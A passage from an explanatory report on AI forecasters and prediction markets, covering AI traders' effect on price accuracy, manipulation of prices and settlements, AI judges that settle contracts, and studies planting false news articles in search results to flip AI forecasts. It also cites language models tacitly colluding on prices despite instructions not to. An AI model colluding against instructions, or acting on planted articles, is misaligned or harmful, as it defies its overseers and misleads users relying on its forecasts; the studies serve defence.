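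The same logic limits the damage, because if too many traders copy, errors grow until research becomes profitable again. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this process in the stock market, where GPT-4 could predict share returns from company news, but the returns became less predictable as more investors used language models. Competition seems to remove errors that many AI traders can see, but it does not correct errors that they all make.

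Better AI could even reduce the amount of new information in prices. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) gives the example of an investor who learns from a supplier that orders are strong. If the investor's AI has already inferred good sales from public reports, this news changes its forecast only a little, so the investor trades less on the news and less of it is reflected in the price. In one of the paper's simulated markets, the precision with which prices revealed private news fell by about 16% after advanced AI arrived and traders retrained their models.

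Wider use of advanced AI can make the market price more useful to some forecasters and less useful to others. In Shimao's simulations of neural networks trading with each other, it raised the value of seeing the price by 12% for a forecaster with limited computing power, because the price reflected analysis that forecaster could not do itself. For an advanced forecaster, the value fell by 7%. The benefit of upgrading to better AI fell by 44%, which gives traders less reason to pay for more analysis of the same public records. The simulations modeled assets like shares, so the percentages may not carry over to prediction markets, but the mechanism plausibly does because most AI forecasters work from public news.

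### Where AI forecasters improve on the price

Alur and colleagues tested whether forecasts from Bridgewater's AI forecaster added information to prediction market prices. They looked for the mixture of forecasts and prices that gave the best Brier score. They used questions from 322 fairly active markets on politics, economics and technology, each taken at five dates.

| Forecast | Brier score |
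|---|---|
| AI forecaster | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.106 |

The best mixture gave the AI a weight of 0.33 and the market 0.67, so an AI forecast of 40% and a market price of 60% would combine to about 53%. The AI was less accurate than the market, but adding its forecasts still improved on the market alone because the two made different errors. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47, so its contribution is probably real but could be small. Some of that contribution may come from later news leaking into the AI's forecasts, since the test used past events.

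On 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, the AI's forecast received 0.87 of the weight when combined with the market price, and adding the price did not help. The AI's Brier score there, 0.075, matches its score when it was shown the price, which would explain the lack of improvement. Without the price it scored 0.085, still better than the price alone at 0.096. Alur and colleagues consider these questions easier, and because there are so few of them, the interval for the weight is wide (0.42 to 1.00).

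A trader needs more than information missing from the market price. In the earlier example, a trader who gave the price two-thirds of the weight would estimate a probability of 0.73, stop trading when the price reached that level, and expect to gain about $1.30 before fees, which the Brier scores do not include.

AI forecasters seem to add most when a market is undecided. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing, without seeing the price. They scored each model by

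1 − (model's Brier score ÷ market's Brier score),

which is positive if the model beat the price.

| Market price | Models that beat it | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points of 50% | 7 of 10 | +0.30 |
| 10 to 20 points away | 2 of 10 | +0.08 |
| 20 to 40 points away | None | −0.19 |
| More than 40 points away | None | −0.69 |

When Claude Opus 4.5 disagreed with the price by more than 20 points, it did better than the market in 81% of cases where the price was near 50%, but in only 20% of cases where the market was nearly certain. Four models beat the price just after a market opened, but none did just before it closed. Across all questions, every model did worse than the market.

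Scores for nearly settled markets make the model's forecasts look worse than they were. If the price is 97%, the model says 90% and the event happens, the model's squared error is about eleven times the market's, although both forecasts were close to the outcome. Still, a model that traded on such forecasts would lose money.

Leaked answers could have helped the models most when the price was near 50%, because knowing the outcome improves a forecast most at that price. But GPT-5.2 beat opening prices by more without web search than with it, so leaks from search cannot explain that result. A greater weakness is that the results have no confidence intervals, and many of the forecasts are for the same markets at different dates.

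Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect few trades, so an AI can find public information that the prices don't yet include. If that is right, AI forecasters are most useful in new and thinly traded markets. However, all ten models did worse than the market price on political questions, so the finding is less useful to governments than it appears from the table.

Both tests also measure what one AI forecaster adds to a price that other traders set. A thousand similar forecasters would add far less than a thousand times as much, because the first few would already have moved the price.

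Real trading has gone worse for general-purpose models. In *Prediction Arena*, six models each started with $10,000 on Kalshi in January 2026 and lost between 16% and 31% in eight weeks. On Polymarket, where they started a month later and could choose among far more markets, they lost about 1% on average. These losses show that somebody was willing and able to take money from AI traders that were wrong, but they don't show what a specialized system could earn, because the models had only basic tools.

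### When similar traders fail together

A market can produce accurate prices even from traders who forecast poorly, as long as their mistakes are independent and cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that the mistakes may not cancel out when many traders run the same model.

In August 2007, many hedge funds used computer models to buy shares that looked cheap and bet against shares that looked expensive. They held equal amounts of each, so that a rise or fall in the whole market would not affect them. On August 7 and 8, many of these funds lost heavily while the market barely moved. By the following week, the press was reporting losses of 5% to 30% for the month at some of the most consistently profitable funds.

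*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) argues that one large fund probably had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Its selling moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Those funds cut their positions to limit losses, which moved prices further. Prices largely recovered on August 10, but funds that had already sold missed part of the gain.

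Borrowing made this worse. A fund with $100 million of its own money and $800 million in shares loses 24% of its money when those shares fall by 3%, and its lenders may then force it to sell even if it is right about what the shares are worth. Other traders also did not step in at once. Khandani and Lo (2011), in a follow-up of the same name that used records of individual trades, concluded that market makers had temporarily withdrawn money starting on August 8.

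The first account rests on indirect evidence, and Khandani and Lo call its hypotheses tentative. The episode is also a mixed precedent for prediction markets. Similar models failed together, and the traders best placed to correct prices were in trouble themselves. But the errors lasted only days, and a trader who has paid in full for a prediction market contract can hold it until the event resolves. The danger would be greater if AI traders borrowed to bet, or if their owners switched them off after a week of losses.

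### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Traders who see an error may also correct only part of it. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several traders know what an asset is worth. Each uses a simple learning algorithm that tries orders of different sizes and comes to favor those that have earned the most. Without communicating, the traders learned to trade cautiously, which kept their profits high and made prices less informative. Full competition would have pushed the price close to the true value and left them little profit.

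This happened in two ways. When there was little random trading and prices were not very efficient, the algorithms all learned to trade aggressively for a while if the price moved too far from its usual level. This cut everyone's profits, so each algorithm earned more by trading with restraint.

In noisier or more efficient markets, the cause was a flaw in learning. For example, large orders might earn $10 on average but sometimes lose $40, while small orders reliably earn $8. An algorithm that loses $40 on a large order may never try another, so it never learns that large orders earn more on average. When every trader makes this mistake, they all trade too little and they all profit.

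The finance writer Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" for behavior that involves no agreement or intent (Brown 2025, *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*). The distinction matters for the law, but the behavior makes the price less informative either way. In the earlier example, a trader who stopped at 0.70 instead of 0.60 would give up only $2 of the $10 and leave half the error in place.

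It is uncertain whether AI forecasters would behave this way. The simulated traders were far simpler than language models, and they all used the same algorithm, which Dou and colleagues say makes collusion easier but is not essential to it. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models tacitly colluded when setting prices, even after being instructed not to. In an open prediction market, a new trader could still profit by correcting the error that remains in the price.

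### If AI takes most of the profit

Most people who trade on prediction markets already lose money. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million trades on Polymarket and found that 1% of the profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. A Bloomberg analysis republished by The Edge Singapore found that a small group of apparent bots took most of the winnings, while everyone else lost $131 million in total. Perhaps few of these bots are AI forecasters, but better forecasting would give machines another advantage. In an experiment by Galanis, AI traders earned less when the traders around them were more capable on average, and people probably would too. Alexander advises readers to stop trading, and so does Kiplinger's *Stop Betting on Prediction Markets*.

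If people follow this advice, markets lose the money that pays for research. AI traders can profit only by trading with someone who disagrees with them, and copies of one model with the same estimate have little reason to trade with each other. Alexander expects bots to compete for the money of "dumb sports fans". That money would support good forecasts of football games but do little for forecasts about policy.

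If people with local knowledge stopped trading, markets would also lose information that no AI can find online, such as what a port manager has heard from ship captains. Galanis cites research on markets that use Hanson's formula, which found that a small minority of informed traders earned the profits and that markets without such traders forecast less well. Losing a few of these traders could make prices disproportionately less accurate.

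AI traders might not make full use of the private knowledge that remains. Galanis gave each of three AI traders part of the information needed to answer a question and let them trade. In the two easier versions, the typical market price implied a nearly 100% chance of the right answer. The figure fell to 73% in a harder version and 50%, no better than chance, in the hardest. Newer models did better on all but the hardest version, where they were confidently wrong less often but still ended near 50%. People have similar trouble inferring what others know from their actions, so this is a reason to want different kinds of traders more than to prefer people.

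Past success would give AI traders influence over questions on which they have no record. Suppose they win 90% of the money in a market by forecasting ordinary elections and interest rates well. They then give an unprecedented event a 20% chance, while human traders give it 50%. The price is about 23%, even if the humans understand this event better. The humans would win money if they were right, but that correction would come after officials had acted on the price.

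A government that wanted better prices on such questions could sponsor a market. With b = 10,000 and a starting price of 0.50, this would cost at most about $6,900. A trader who corrected an error like the one in the example would then earn about $1,050, enough to pay for research that an $8 AI forecast does not include, such as a day of phone calls to local people.

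## Manipulating prices, outcomes and settlements

Market prices can be wrong because traders make honest mistakes or because someone deliberately distorts them. If a contract pays out when a drug regulator approves a new vaccine by June, a manipulator can buy "yes" to make approval look likely, put pressure on the regulator's staff, or influence whoever rules on whether a partial approval counts. Distorting the price usually loses money in the market, so it is worthwhile only if someone elsewhere acts on the false price. A manipulator who changes the event or the ruling profits from the contract itself, at the expense of traders whose forecasts were sound.

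### How a manipulator could improve a price

Robin Hanson, who designed the market-making formula in the earlier examples, argues that manipulators are good for prediction markets. In his Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators*, he replies to a writer who feared that coal and oil interests would distort markets on climate change. Hanson argues that companies trading at false prices lose money to traders who know better, and that the prospect of easy money leads more traders to do the research needed to win it.

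Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, adapted a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle to make this argument. In the simplest version of Kyle's model, one trader knows what a contract is worth and others trade at random. A market maker sees only the total of their orders and sets the price at its best estimate of the value. If the true value is typically σ_v away from the public estimate, and random orders typically come to σ_u contracts, the informed trader expects to earn

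σ_v × σ_u / 2.

The informed trader buys or sells more when there are more random orders to hide among, so the price reflects half of the variance that the trader knows about, however much random trading there is.

Suppose σ_v is 20 cents, σ_u is 100 contracts, and researching the true value costs $25. Trading on that research would earn only $10, so nobody does it and the price is typically off by 20 cents. Then a manipulator arrives whose orders are equally unpredictable and typically come to 300 contracts. Random orders now typically total 316 contracts (√(100² + 300²)), and trading on the research would earn about $32. Someone therefore pays for the research, and the typical error falls to 14 cents.

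Only the unpredictable part of the manipulation matters. If everyone knows that an oil company always pushes a price up by 10 points, they subtract 10 points. Hanson and Oprea found that the average price a manipulator aims for has no effect on prices, while greater uncertainty about that aim can make them more accurate.

This claim is about averages, so a particular purchase still moves the price and may mislead an official who reads it that afternoon. According to a passage from the paper quoted on Overcoming Bias, the model also assumes that traders have unlimited money, don't mind risk, pay no trading costs and know how badly a single manipulator wants to move the price. A reader there objected that this tests the best case. The objection is fair, because limited money and trading costs are among the main reasons traders don't fully correct a manipulated price.

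AI forecasters strengthen one part of the argument. At a cost of $8, the research in the example would be profitable even without a manipulator. A program can also monitor thousands of small markets for sudden price moves, which no person would do for a few dollars of profit.

### Attempts to move prices

People have tried to manipulate election markets for well over a century. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied election betting on Wall Street from 1880 to 1944. In 1916, bettors staked $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Supporters of both parties bet openly, and Tammany Hall, the Democratic machine in New York City, reputedly kept a betting fund.

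Newspapers reported accusations of manipulation on about 2% of the days with betting odds. In presidential races, the price moved by about 3.5 points on the day of an alleged attack and was back in its earlier range two days later. When state and city races are included, prices were still above their earlier range five days after alleged attacks that favored Democrats. These records show only when someone alleged manipulation, so real news may have caused some of the price moves.

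In a clearer case, on October 15, 2004, a single trader on the exchange TradeSports sold contracts on George W. Bush's re-election, and the price fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Within another three minutes, it was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. After a smaller attack in September, the price took about 45 minutes to recover.

Rhode and Strumpf also describe an experiment in the Iowa Electronic Markets, where one of them made 11 rounds of random trades on the 2000 presidential race. The trades came to $3,116, about 2% of the market's total volume. Half of their effect on prices disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve.

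Markets on presidential races are among the most closely watched, so they are a poor guide to the rest. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports the 817-market experiment that Galanis cites. It was run on Manifold, where users traded play money that they could convert into charitable donations. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly raised each market's price by 5 points, lowered it by 5 points or left it alone. They chose markets in which a 5-point move cost no more than $2 at the donation rate.

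The two sets of trades opened a gap of 10 points between the raised and lowered prices. It was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. More than half of this correction came in the first week, and it was slower after that. How much of the gap other traders closed in the first week depended on the market:

| Feature | Gap closed in markets with it | Gap closed in markets without it |
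|---|---|---|
| A matching question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Some trading in the previous day | 51% | 19% |

Only the last difference is significant at the 5% level, though the other two come close. All three make sense, because a Metaculus forecast gives traders a reason to doubt the price, and the price can't be corrected unless someone trades.

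A second experiment used 110 Manifold markets whose currency traders could exchange for dollars. Prices again only partly reversed over six days, so play money does not explain the result. The average trade cost $15.72 and moved the price by 4 points. At that rate, someone could shift a thousand thin markets for about $16,000.

These effects lasted longer than those of the attack on TradeSports, perhaps because the pushes were smaller. Traders are more likely to take a 5-point move for news than a fall of 44 points in three minutes, which looks like a mistake or a trick. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a patient manipulator who made repeated small trades could do better than they did.

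Bots looking for mispriced markets already did much of the trading on Manifold, but they did not prevent any of this. AI forecasters could do better because they can research the question, but only if they give their research more weight than the price. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a false price never recovers if traders adopt it as their own estimate.

Laboratory experiments give mixed results for a related reason. In Oprea, Porter and colleagues' *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, some traders earned a bonus for misleading people who forecast from the price. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports that these traders tried to mislead the forecasters but did not make their forecasts less accurate. The manipulators also bore their own trading losses, which discouraged them from trading aggressively to move the price.

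Deck and colleagues removed that restraint in an experiment where eight traders each received a clue about whether an asset was worth 100 or 0. Each clue had a two-thirds chance of being right. If six clues pointed to 100 and two to 0, a market that combined them perfectly would price the asset at 94. Manipulators with plenty of cash knew the true value and earned money only when forecasters watching the market invested in the wrong outcome. They made prices uninformative and misled the forecasters.

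The experiment was designed to favor the manipulators, and each version ran in only one session, so it shows what is possible more than what is typical. But a government that wants to hide a planned attack, like the experiment's manipulators, would not care about trading losses. Deck and colleagues also found that the manipulators mostly distorted completed trades, while unfilled offers to buy or sell remained informative. An AI forecaster could read those offers as easily as the latest price.

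### What a false price is worth

How far a large trader can move a price depends on its share of the money and how extreme its orders are. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market with 100 well-informed traders and one large trader with a fixed, mistaken opinion. If each trader's demand is proportional to its money and to the gap between its estimate and the price, the price settles where

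(1 − ρ)(true value − price) + ρ(large trader's estimate − price) = 0,

where ρ is the large trader's share of the money. The price is then wrong by ρ times the large trader's own error.

Smart and colleagues found that a large trader needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error. This result makes markets look safer than they are, because the trader overestimated the true value by only 10 points, so 40% of the money moved the price by 4 points. A manipulator can trade as if its estimate were much further from the true value. If the true chance is 50% and the manipulator trades as if it were 90%, it moves the price by the same 4 points with only 10% of the money.

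The equation also assumes that the other traders ignore the price when they estimate the probability. If they give the price a weight of h and their own information the rest, the error becomes

ρ × (large trader's error) / [ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − h)].

| Weight that other traders give the price | Error caused by a manipulator with 10% of the money |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 points |
| 0.5 | 7 points |
| 0.9 | 21 points |

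At moderate weights, the damage is limited. In Smart and colleagues' simulations, moderate herding likewise barely slowed the price's recovery from a shock. But a market full of AI traders that mostly copy the price would be easy to manipulate, even though copying is usually sensible for each of them.

Whether the push is worth making depends on who acts on the price. Under Hanson's formula, someone who pushes a price from its true level p to a false level q expects to lose

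b × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

With b = 10,000, moving a price from 0.50 to 0.80 costs about $2,200 on average. Suppose this raises the chance that a ministry delays a regulation by one percentage point. For a company that would gain $1 million from the delay, that increase is worth $10,000, more than four times the average cost of moving the price.

Moving a price slightly costs far less than moving it a long way. Imagine that 200 grain importers use AI agents that buy extra stock whenever the market price implies more than a 50% chance that a shipping lane will close. The price is 45%, which is accurate. A grain dealer who pushes it to 51% has to put up about $1,150 but expects to lose only $72. If each importer then buys enough to earn the dealer another $100, the dealer earns an extra $20,000. A human buyer might question a six-point rise with no news behind it, but an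 agent with a fixed threshold would place the order.

The publicity from manipulating a price can also be worth the cost. The October 2004 attack on TradeSports cost only $20,000 and got wide press coverage, at a time when a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal cost $200,000. Nobody knows whether the trader wanted publicity. Chatbots could now spread a manipulated price more widely by quoting it to people who never look at prediction markets.

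A manipulated price only needs to last until someone acts on it. Few people would have made a decision during the three minutes when Bush's price collapsed, but an AI agent that checks prices every minute could have. Averaging prices over a day would protect the agent from brief attacks, but not from small distortions that last for weeks.

Exchanges can also limit trades. Huang and Shoham show in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* that a manipulator who does not care about losses will pretend to have very strong evidence. They propose capping how far a trade can move the price. Some older markets instead capped each person's stake, as PredictIt did at $3,500, but Kalshi has said it can handle single trades of up to $100 million. A cap per account would also have little effect if one person could run hundreds of AI traders under different names.

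Caps on how much a trader can bet also restrict large traders who are sometimes right. In 2024, a French trader bet about $45 million on Donald Trump through Polymarket. The bets temporarily pushed up the price and led to suspicions of manipulation, but Trump won the election.

### Betting on an event one can change

Hanson's argument does not cover a trader who can change the event. A trader who correctly thinks a factory is on schedule will buy contracts that pay if it opens on time, and will lose to someone who bets against the opening and then calls a strike. The incentive to change the event grows with the number of contracts a trader holds. At 5 cents each, $5,000 buys 100,000 contracts, which pay $100,000 if the unlikely event happens. The buyer could offer half of that to the person who decides whether it happens, or threaten them instead.

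*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a contract whose outcome traders could influence by buying or selling bitcoin. In February 2026, Polymarket launched contracts that pay if bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. In a typical window, people traded about 105,000 contracts, each paying at most $1, and about $3 million of bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Although the bitcoin market is much larger, a tiny change in bitcoin's price can decide the bet when the price is close to where it started.

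After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. In the 6% of windows with nearly even odds, the increase was 3.9 times as large as in the rest. About a quarter of the price move in those windows then reversed within ten seconds, as would be expected if the trades weren't based on new information.

Dai and colleagues classified the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. They then looked at what happened when the late trading went against the side that was ahead.

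| Odds just before the end | Trailing side won in normal windows | Trailing side won after a push in its favor |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | 41% | 65% |
| 90% to 100% for the leader | 1% | 34% |

An AI forecaster that gave the leader a 97% chance would have been well calibrated in normal windows but badly wrong in these. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation, because choosing windows with heavy late trading also selects those in which bitcoin's price moved sharply for ordinary reasons, and such moves can also change which side wins.

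Over two months, 821 of about 243,000 accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. Dai and colleagues identified the 821 accounts by their profits, so some may have belonged to lucky traders rather than manipulators. But these accounts only broke even in the other windows. Hedging is also an unlikely explanation, because a trader has little reason to hedge an almost decided bet by buying bitcoin seconds before the bet ends.

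The best evidence is that the pattern depended on the contract's length. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts settled by the same rule, but trading on Binance rose by only 7% as they ended, and bitcoin's price did not reverse. A longer window gives the price more time to move away from its starting point, so a small push is less likely to decide the bet.

In August 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported the study, Polymarket began to settle the five-minute contracts on an average price, and it soon set the averaging period to the last 60 seconds. A trader who pushes bitcoin's price for ten seconds moves this average by only a sixth as much, and so must push the price six times as far to have the same effect as before. If the price moves in proportion to the size of an order, the trader needs an order six times as large and pays six times the average markup on it, so the push costs about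 36 times as much.

The unusual late trading largely disappeared after the change. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts identified by the same method made $7.4 million in manipulated windows, but they made only $8,000 in the next 79 days. Accounts that had won by luck would also have earned less afterward, so the shift in trading on Binance is stronger evidence than the fall in profits.

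Averaging can protect prices from manipulation, but not an event that one person controls. In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out words that people had bet would be said on it. Armstrong treated it as a joke, but anyone who knew of the plan beforehand could have profited. AI forecasters would make such opportunities easier to find, because a program could search thousands of contracts for those that depend on one junior official, referee or reporter. An old New York rule dealt with part of this problem by taking away the vote of anyone who bet on an election.

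US law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". In 2026, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, repeated this requirement for event contracts. Dai and colleagues argue that very short-term contracts on asset prices raise this concern about manipulation. Such contracts are spreading, and Kalshi now offers 15-minute bets on gold and silver.

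Macey and Enriques (2026), two law professors, want exchanges and the CFTC to refuse contracts on narrow outcomes that traders can influence or control, and on events that create strong incentives to do harm or leak secrets. Refusing a contract means no one has to prove afterward what a trader intended. Intent could be especially hard to prove if an AI trader had learned by trial and error to buy bitcoin just before settlement, without anyone telling it to manipulate the price.

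Insider trading is a different problem, since an insider's trades usually make the price more accurate. Under the misappropriation theory in US law, it is illegal to trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. A soldier who bets on a secret raid would breach such a duty, but an analyst who works out from public shipping records that a raid is likely would not. Macey and Enriques would let people trade on information they obtained lawfully, which would protect most research by AI forecasters. An insider's bet can also reveal a secret by moving the price. If AI agents watch thousands of quiet markets, even a small bet by the soldier could alert the raid's targets.

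### Ruling on what happened

A ruling on a contract's outcome can be wrong even when nobody disputes the facts. If two governments announce a ceasefire but sign nothing, someone must decide whether a contract on a "ceasefire agreement" pays. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes how Kalshi, one of the two largest exchanges, makes these decisions. Its employees check the sources that the contract names and pass unclear cases to a committee.

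Polymarket settles many of its markets through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If nobody challenges the answer within a set period, between two hours and two days, it stands. People challenge about 1.5% of proposals. Holders of UMA's digital tokens vote on the disputed cases, and those who vote for the losing answer pay a penalty.

The system should be safe as long as buying enough votes costs more than an attacker would earn from a false ruling. That condition becomes harder to meet as more money depends on each ruling. The penalty also gives voters a reason to vote as they expect others to, which usually but not always means voting for the truth.

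AI judges are much cheaper. UMA's own AI judge rules correctly about 90% of the time and costs half a cent per ruling. Another, from the data company Chainlink, was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only about 85% of politics and cryptocurrency questions. Asking several models is an obvious way to catch such mistakes, so Kota had GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 rule on 1,189 past Kalshi questions. All three received the same search results, and Kota counted Kalshi's own rulings as correct.

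| Method | Rulings that matched Kalshi's |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Vote weighted by the models' confidence | 83.4% |
| Debate among the models | about 76% |

If three judges were each right 82% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right 91% of the time. The models' vote was far less accurate than that because their errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. Debate reduced accuracy further because models that had been right switched to wrong answers that other models stated confidently.

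The events had already happened, so luck does not inflate these correlations as it does with forecasts. But the models shared any gaps in the search results, so part of the similarity may come from missing evidence rather than similar reasoning. Models that searched separately might make more varied mistakes. Newer and larger models would probably make fewer mistakes, since GPT-5 Nano is a small model built to be cheap.

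Kota suggests letting AI settle only the questions on which all three models agree with high confidence, and sending the rest to people. The models met that standard on 47% of the questions, and 97.9% of those rulings were right. About 12 of the roughly 560 rulings were wrong, and because the models agreed on them, they would not have been sent to people. One such mistake could be expensive in a market with millions of dollars at stake.

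A trader who knows which models an exchange uses could also look for these mistakes in advance. The trader could run the models on thousands of contracts for a few dollars, find the ones they would settle incorrectly, and bet on those incorrect outcomes. Human judges are harder to test this way. An exchange could keep its choice of models secret, but then traders could not check how it settles their bets.

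The danger is greater if the AI traders use the same models as the AI judges. Suppose AI traders misread a contract's rules and push "yes" to 80 cents when the right answer is "no". Normally, someone who reads the rules carefully can buy "no" at 20 cents and collect $1. If the AI judge misreads the rules in the same way, that trader loses the 20 cents and the AI traders get paid. Their mistake then counts as a correct forecast in their accuracy records. A right to appeal to a person would help if someone notices the mistake before the deadline.

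If AI traders and AI judges both search the web, a manipulator could plant one false article that sways both the market price and the ruling.

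## Planting false news for AI forecasters to read

Publishing a false news story costs almost nothing, while moving a market price takes money, some of which the manipulator usually loses. If AI forecasters find the story and treat it as true, they will trade on it or repeat it to their users.

Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *One Fabrication Is Enough* that AI forecasters use news search services that index paid press-release wires, syndicated feeds and outlets with poor reputations as well as major newspapers, so anyone can publish something that a forecaster may find. A language model has little means of checking a report about recent events, because its training ended before they happened.

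One article can also reach many forecasters at once. Suppose 500 importers each ask an AI forecaster whether a port will close next week. A false report of a dock strike could appear in all 500 forecasters' search results, because the forecasters search for similar things and rely on a few search services. Their forecasts would be wrong in the same direction even if their models came from different companies.

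Thorough research increases the risk that a forecaster will come across a planted article. If each search has a 17% chance of returning the article, a forecaster that searches once will probably miss it, but one that makes twelve independent searches has an 89% chance of finding it (1 − 0.83¹²).

### Tests on leading systems

Zhang and Stadie used 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic data. They tested five frontier models, including GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Their simplest system searched once and gave the model five passages of news. They also rebuilt two leading ForecastBench entrants from published descriptions: Bridgewater's forecaster, which Stadie helped develop, and an xAI system that averages eight runs of Grok. All the systems searched stored collections of real news, and the researchers added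 a false article about each question to these collections.

In one set of tests, the researchers gave the false article directly to the model. In the simple system, 82% of the stock forecasts that had pointed the other way switched to the article's side, as did 74% of such market forecasts. A stock forecast counted as switched if a predicted rise became a fall or the reverse, and a market forecast if it crossed 50%. Some forecasts switch by chance, especially when they start close to the dividing line. When the researchers reran the system without a false article, 17% of the same stock forecasts switched.

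Those rates apply only once a system has read the article. The table shows the results when the systems searched for themselves. "Found" is how often a system's search returned the article, and "switched" is the share of opposing forecasts that moved to the article's side, whether or not the system found it.

| Topic | Simple system: found | Switched | Bridgewater's system: found | Switched | xAI's system: found | Switched |
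|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% | 33% | 88% | 33% | 90% | 41% |
| Sports | 23% | 16% | 88% | 22% | 85% | 26% |
| Politics | 33% | 31% | 98% | 63% | 97% | 74% |
| Economic data | 28% | 30% | 89% | 46% | 83% | 57% |

On stocks, the simple system and Bridgewater's system switched equally often. Most of the switches by Bridgewater's system came from reading the article, which it usually found. The simple system rarely found it, so most of its switches happened by chance. The results for politics are the most worrying, because chance explains little of them. On market questions, only 5% of the simple system's opposing forecasts switched when it had not found the article.

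In one example, xAI's system found a false report that regulators had fined Disney $2.5 billion. Its five-day forecast for Disney's shares changed from a 1.4% rise to a 2.4% fall.

Reading more news gave some protection. Each copy in Bridgewater's system read about 22 passages, and 54% of the system's opposing stock forecasts switched after it read the false article, compared with 80% for the simple system using the same models. But the choice of model mattered more than the procedure. When Zhang and Stadie ran Bridgewater's procedure with Grok 4.20, 96% of the opposing forecasts switched.

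In 29% of the runs with a false article, the supervisor model in Bridgewater's system wrote that only one report described the event or that other coverage did not mention it. But the system lets the supervisor replace the copies' average forecast only when it is highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

To check whether any new article would have the same effect, Zhang and Stadie put a genuine one in the same position. It changed 22% of stock decisions, while the false article changed 64%. On market questions, the figures were 17% and 52%. The false articles therefore had their effect mainly because of what they reported. The comparison does not show that models give more weight to false news than to equally dramatic true news, because the researchers had not chosen the genuine articles to contradict the forecasts. A forecaster should revise its forecast for Disney if it reads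 about a $2.5 billion fine and has no reason to doubt the report.

The models' handling of contradictory reports is harder to defend. After reading two false articles that pointed in opposite directions, they usually mentioned the conflict but still gave a confident forecast. Without the articles, one model forecast a 0.6% rise in Texas Instruments shares. With both, it forecast a 4% rise when the good news came first and a 6.5% fall when the bad news came first. Order usually had a smaller effect, but a user who saw only one of these forecasts would have had no warning that it depended so heavily on the order of the articles.

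### A larger archive and weaker models

Each of Zhang and Stadie's stored collections held only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages, so the false articles had little competition. On questions about whether a price would pass a certain level, genuine price reports outranked the false articles, which searches found only 5% of the time. Forecasts may therefore be easier to manipulate on subjects with little coverage, including many that small prediction markets and policy advisers deal with.

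*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) used a much larger archive, with 17.4 million articles from more than 10,000 publishers, and searches still returned 84% of the false articles. However, the search tool ranked articles by how closely they matched the question, while a commercial search engine may also consider a site's reputation. Neither study therefore shows how often a false article would turn up on the open web.

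Lu and Zhang tested three forecasters, built on small open models, on 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench. For one forecaster, a single false article pointing toward "yes" raised 56% of the forecasts that had been below 50% to above 50%. Five false articles raised one forecast of the chance that Tether, a company that issues a digital currency, would become insolvent from 15% to 95%. The market price was 9%, and Tether did not become insolvent.

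As a control, Lu and Zhang also tested five balanced articles on the same topic. These moved between 17% and 32% of forecasts from one side of 50% to the other, so part of the false articles' apparent effect came from adding relevant text. After subtracting the balanced articles' average effect, they found that five false articles still moved forecasts by 13 to 23 percentage points.

The publisher's name made almost no difference. The same articles moved forecasts by 21.5 points when attributed to a major news agency, 21.2 when attributed to an obscure site and 21.4 when attributed to an outlet common in the archive. A careful human reader would probably trust the news agency more.

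These were poor forecasters even before anyone misled them. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.184 to 0.250, while always answering 15%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", would have scored a better 0.127. The study alone is therefore weak evidence about the best AI forecasters, but Zhang and Stadie's results suggest that better models have the same weakness.

Some changes that make an AI forecaster more accurate may also make it more vulnerable to planted false news. Lu and Zhang's most accurate forecaster kept only the articles it rated most relevant, and it rated the false ones highly. False articles made up about three-quarters of what it read, compared with two-fifths for a less selective version, and they moved its forecasts slightly more.

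### Why accuracy scores miss the harm

Zhang and Stadie found that false articles hardly changed the average accuracy of the simple system's stock forecasts. It predicted the right direction 48% of the time without them and 52% of the time with them, a difference that could be chance. The average hides two large changes:

| | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Article happened to point the right way | 46% | 86% |
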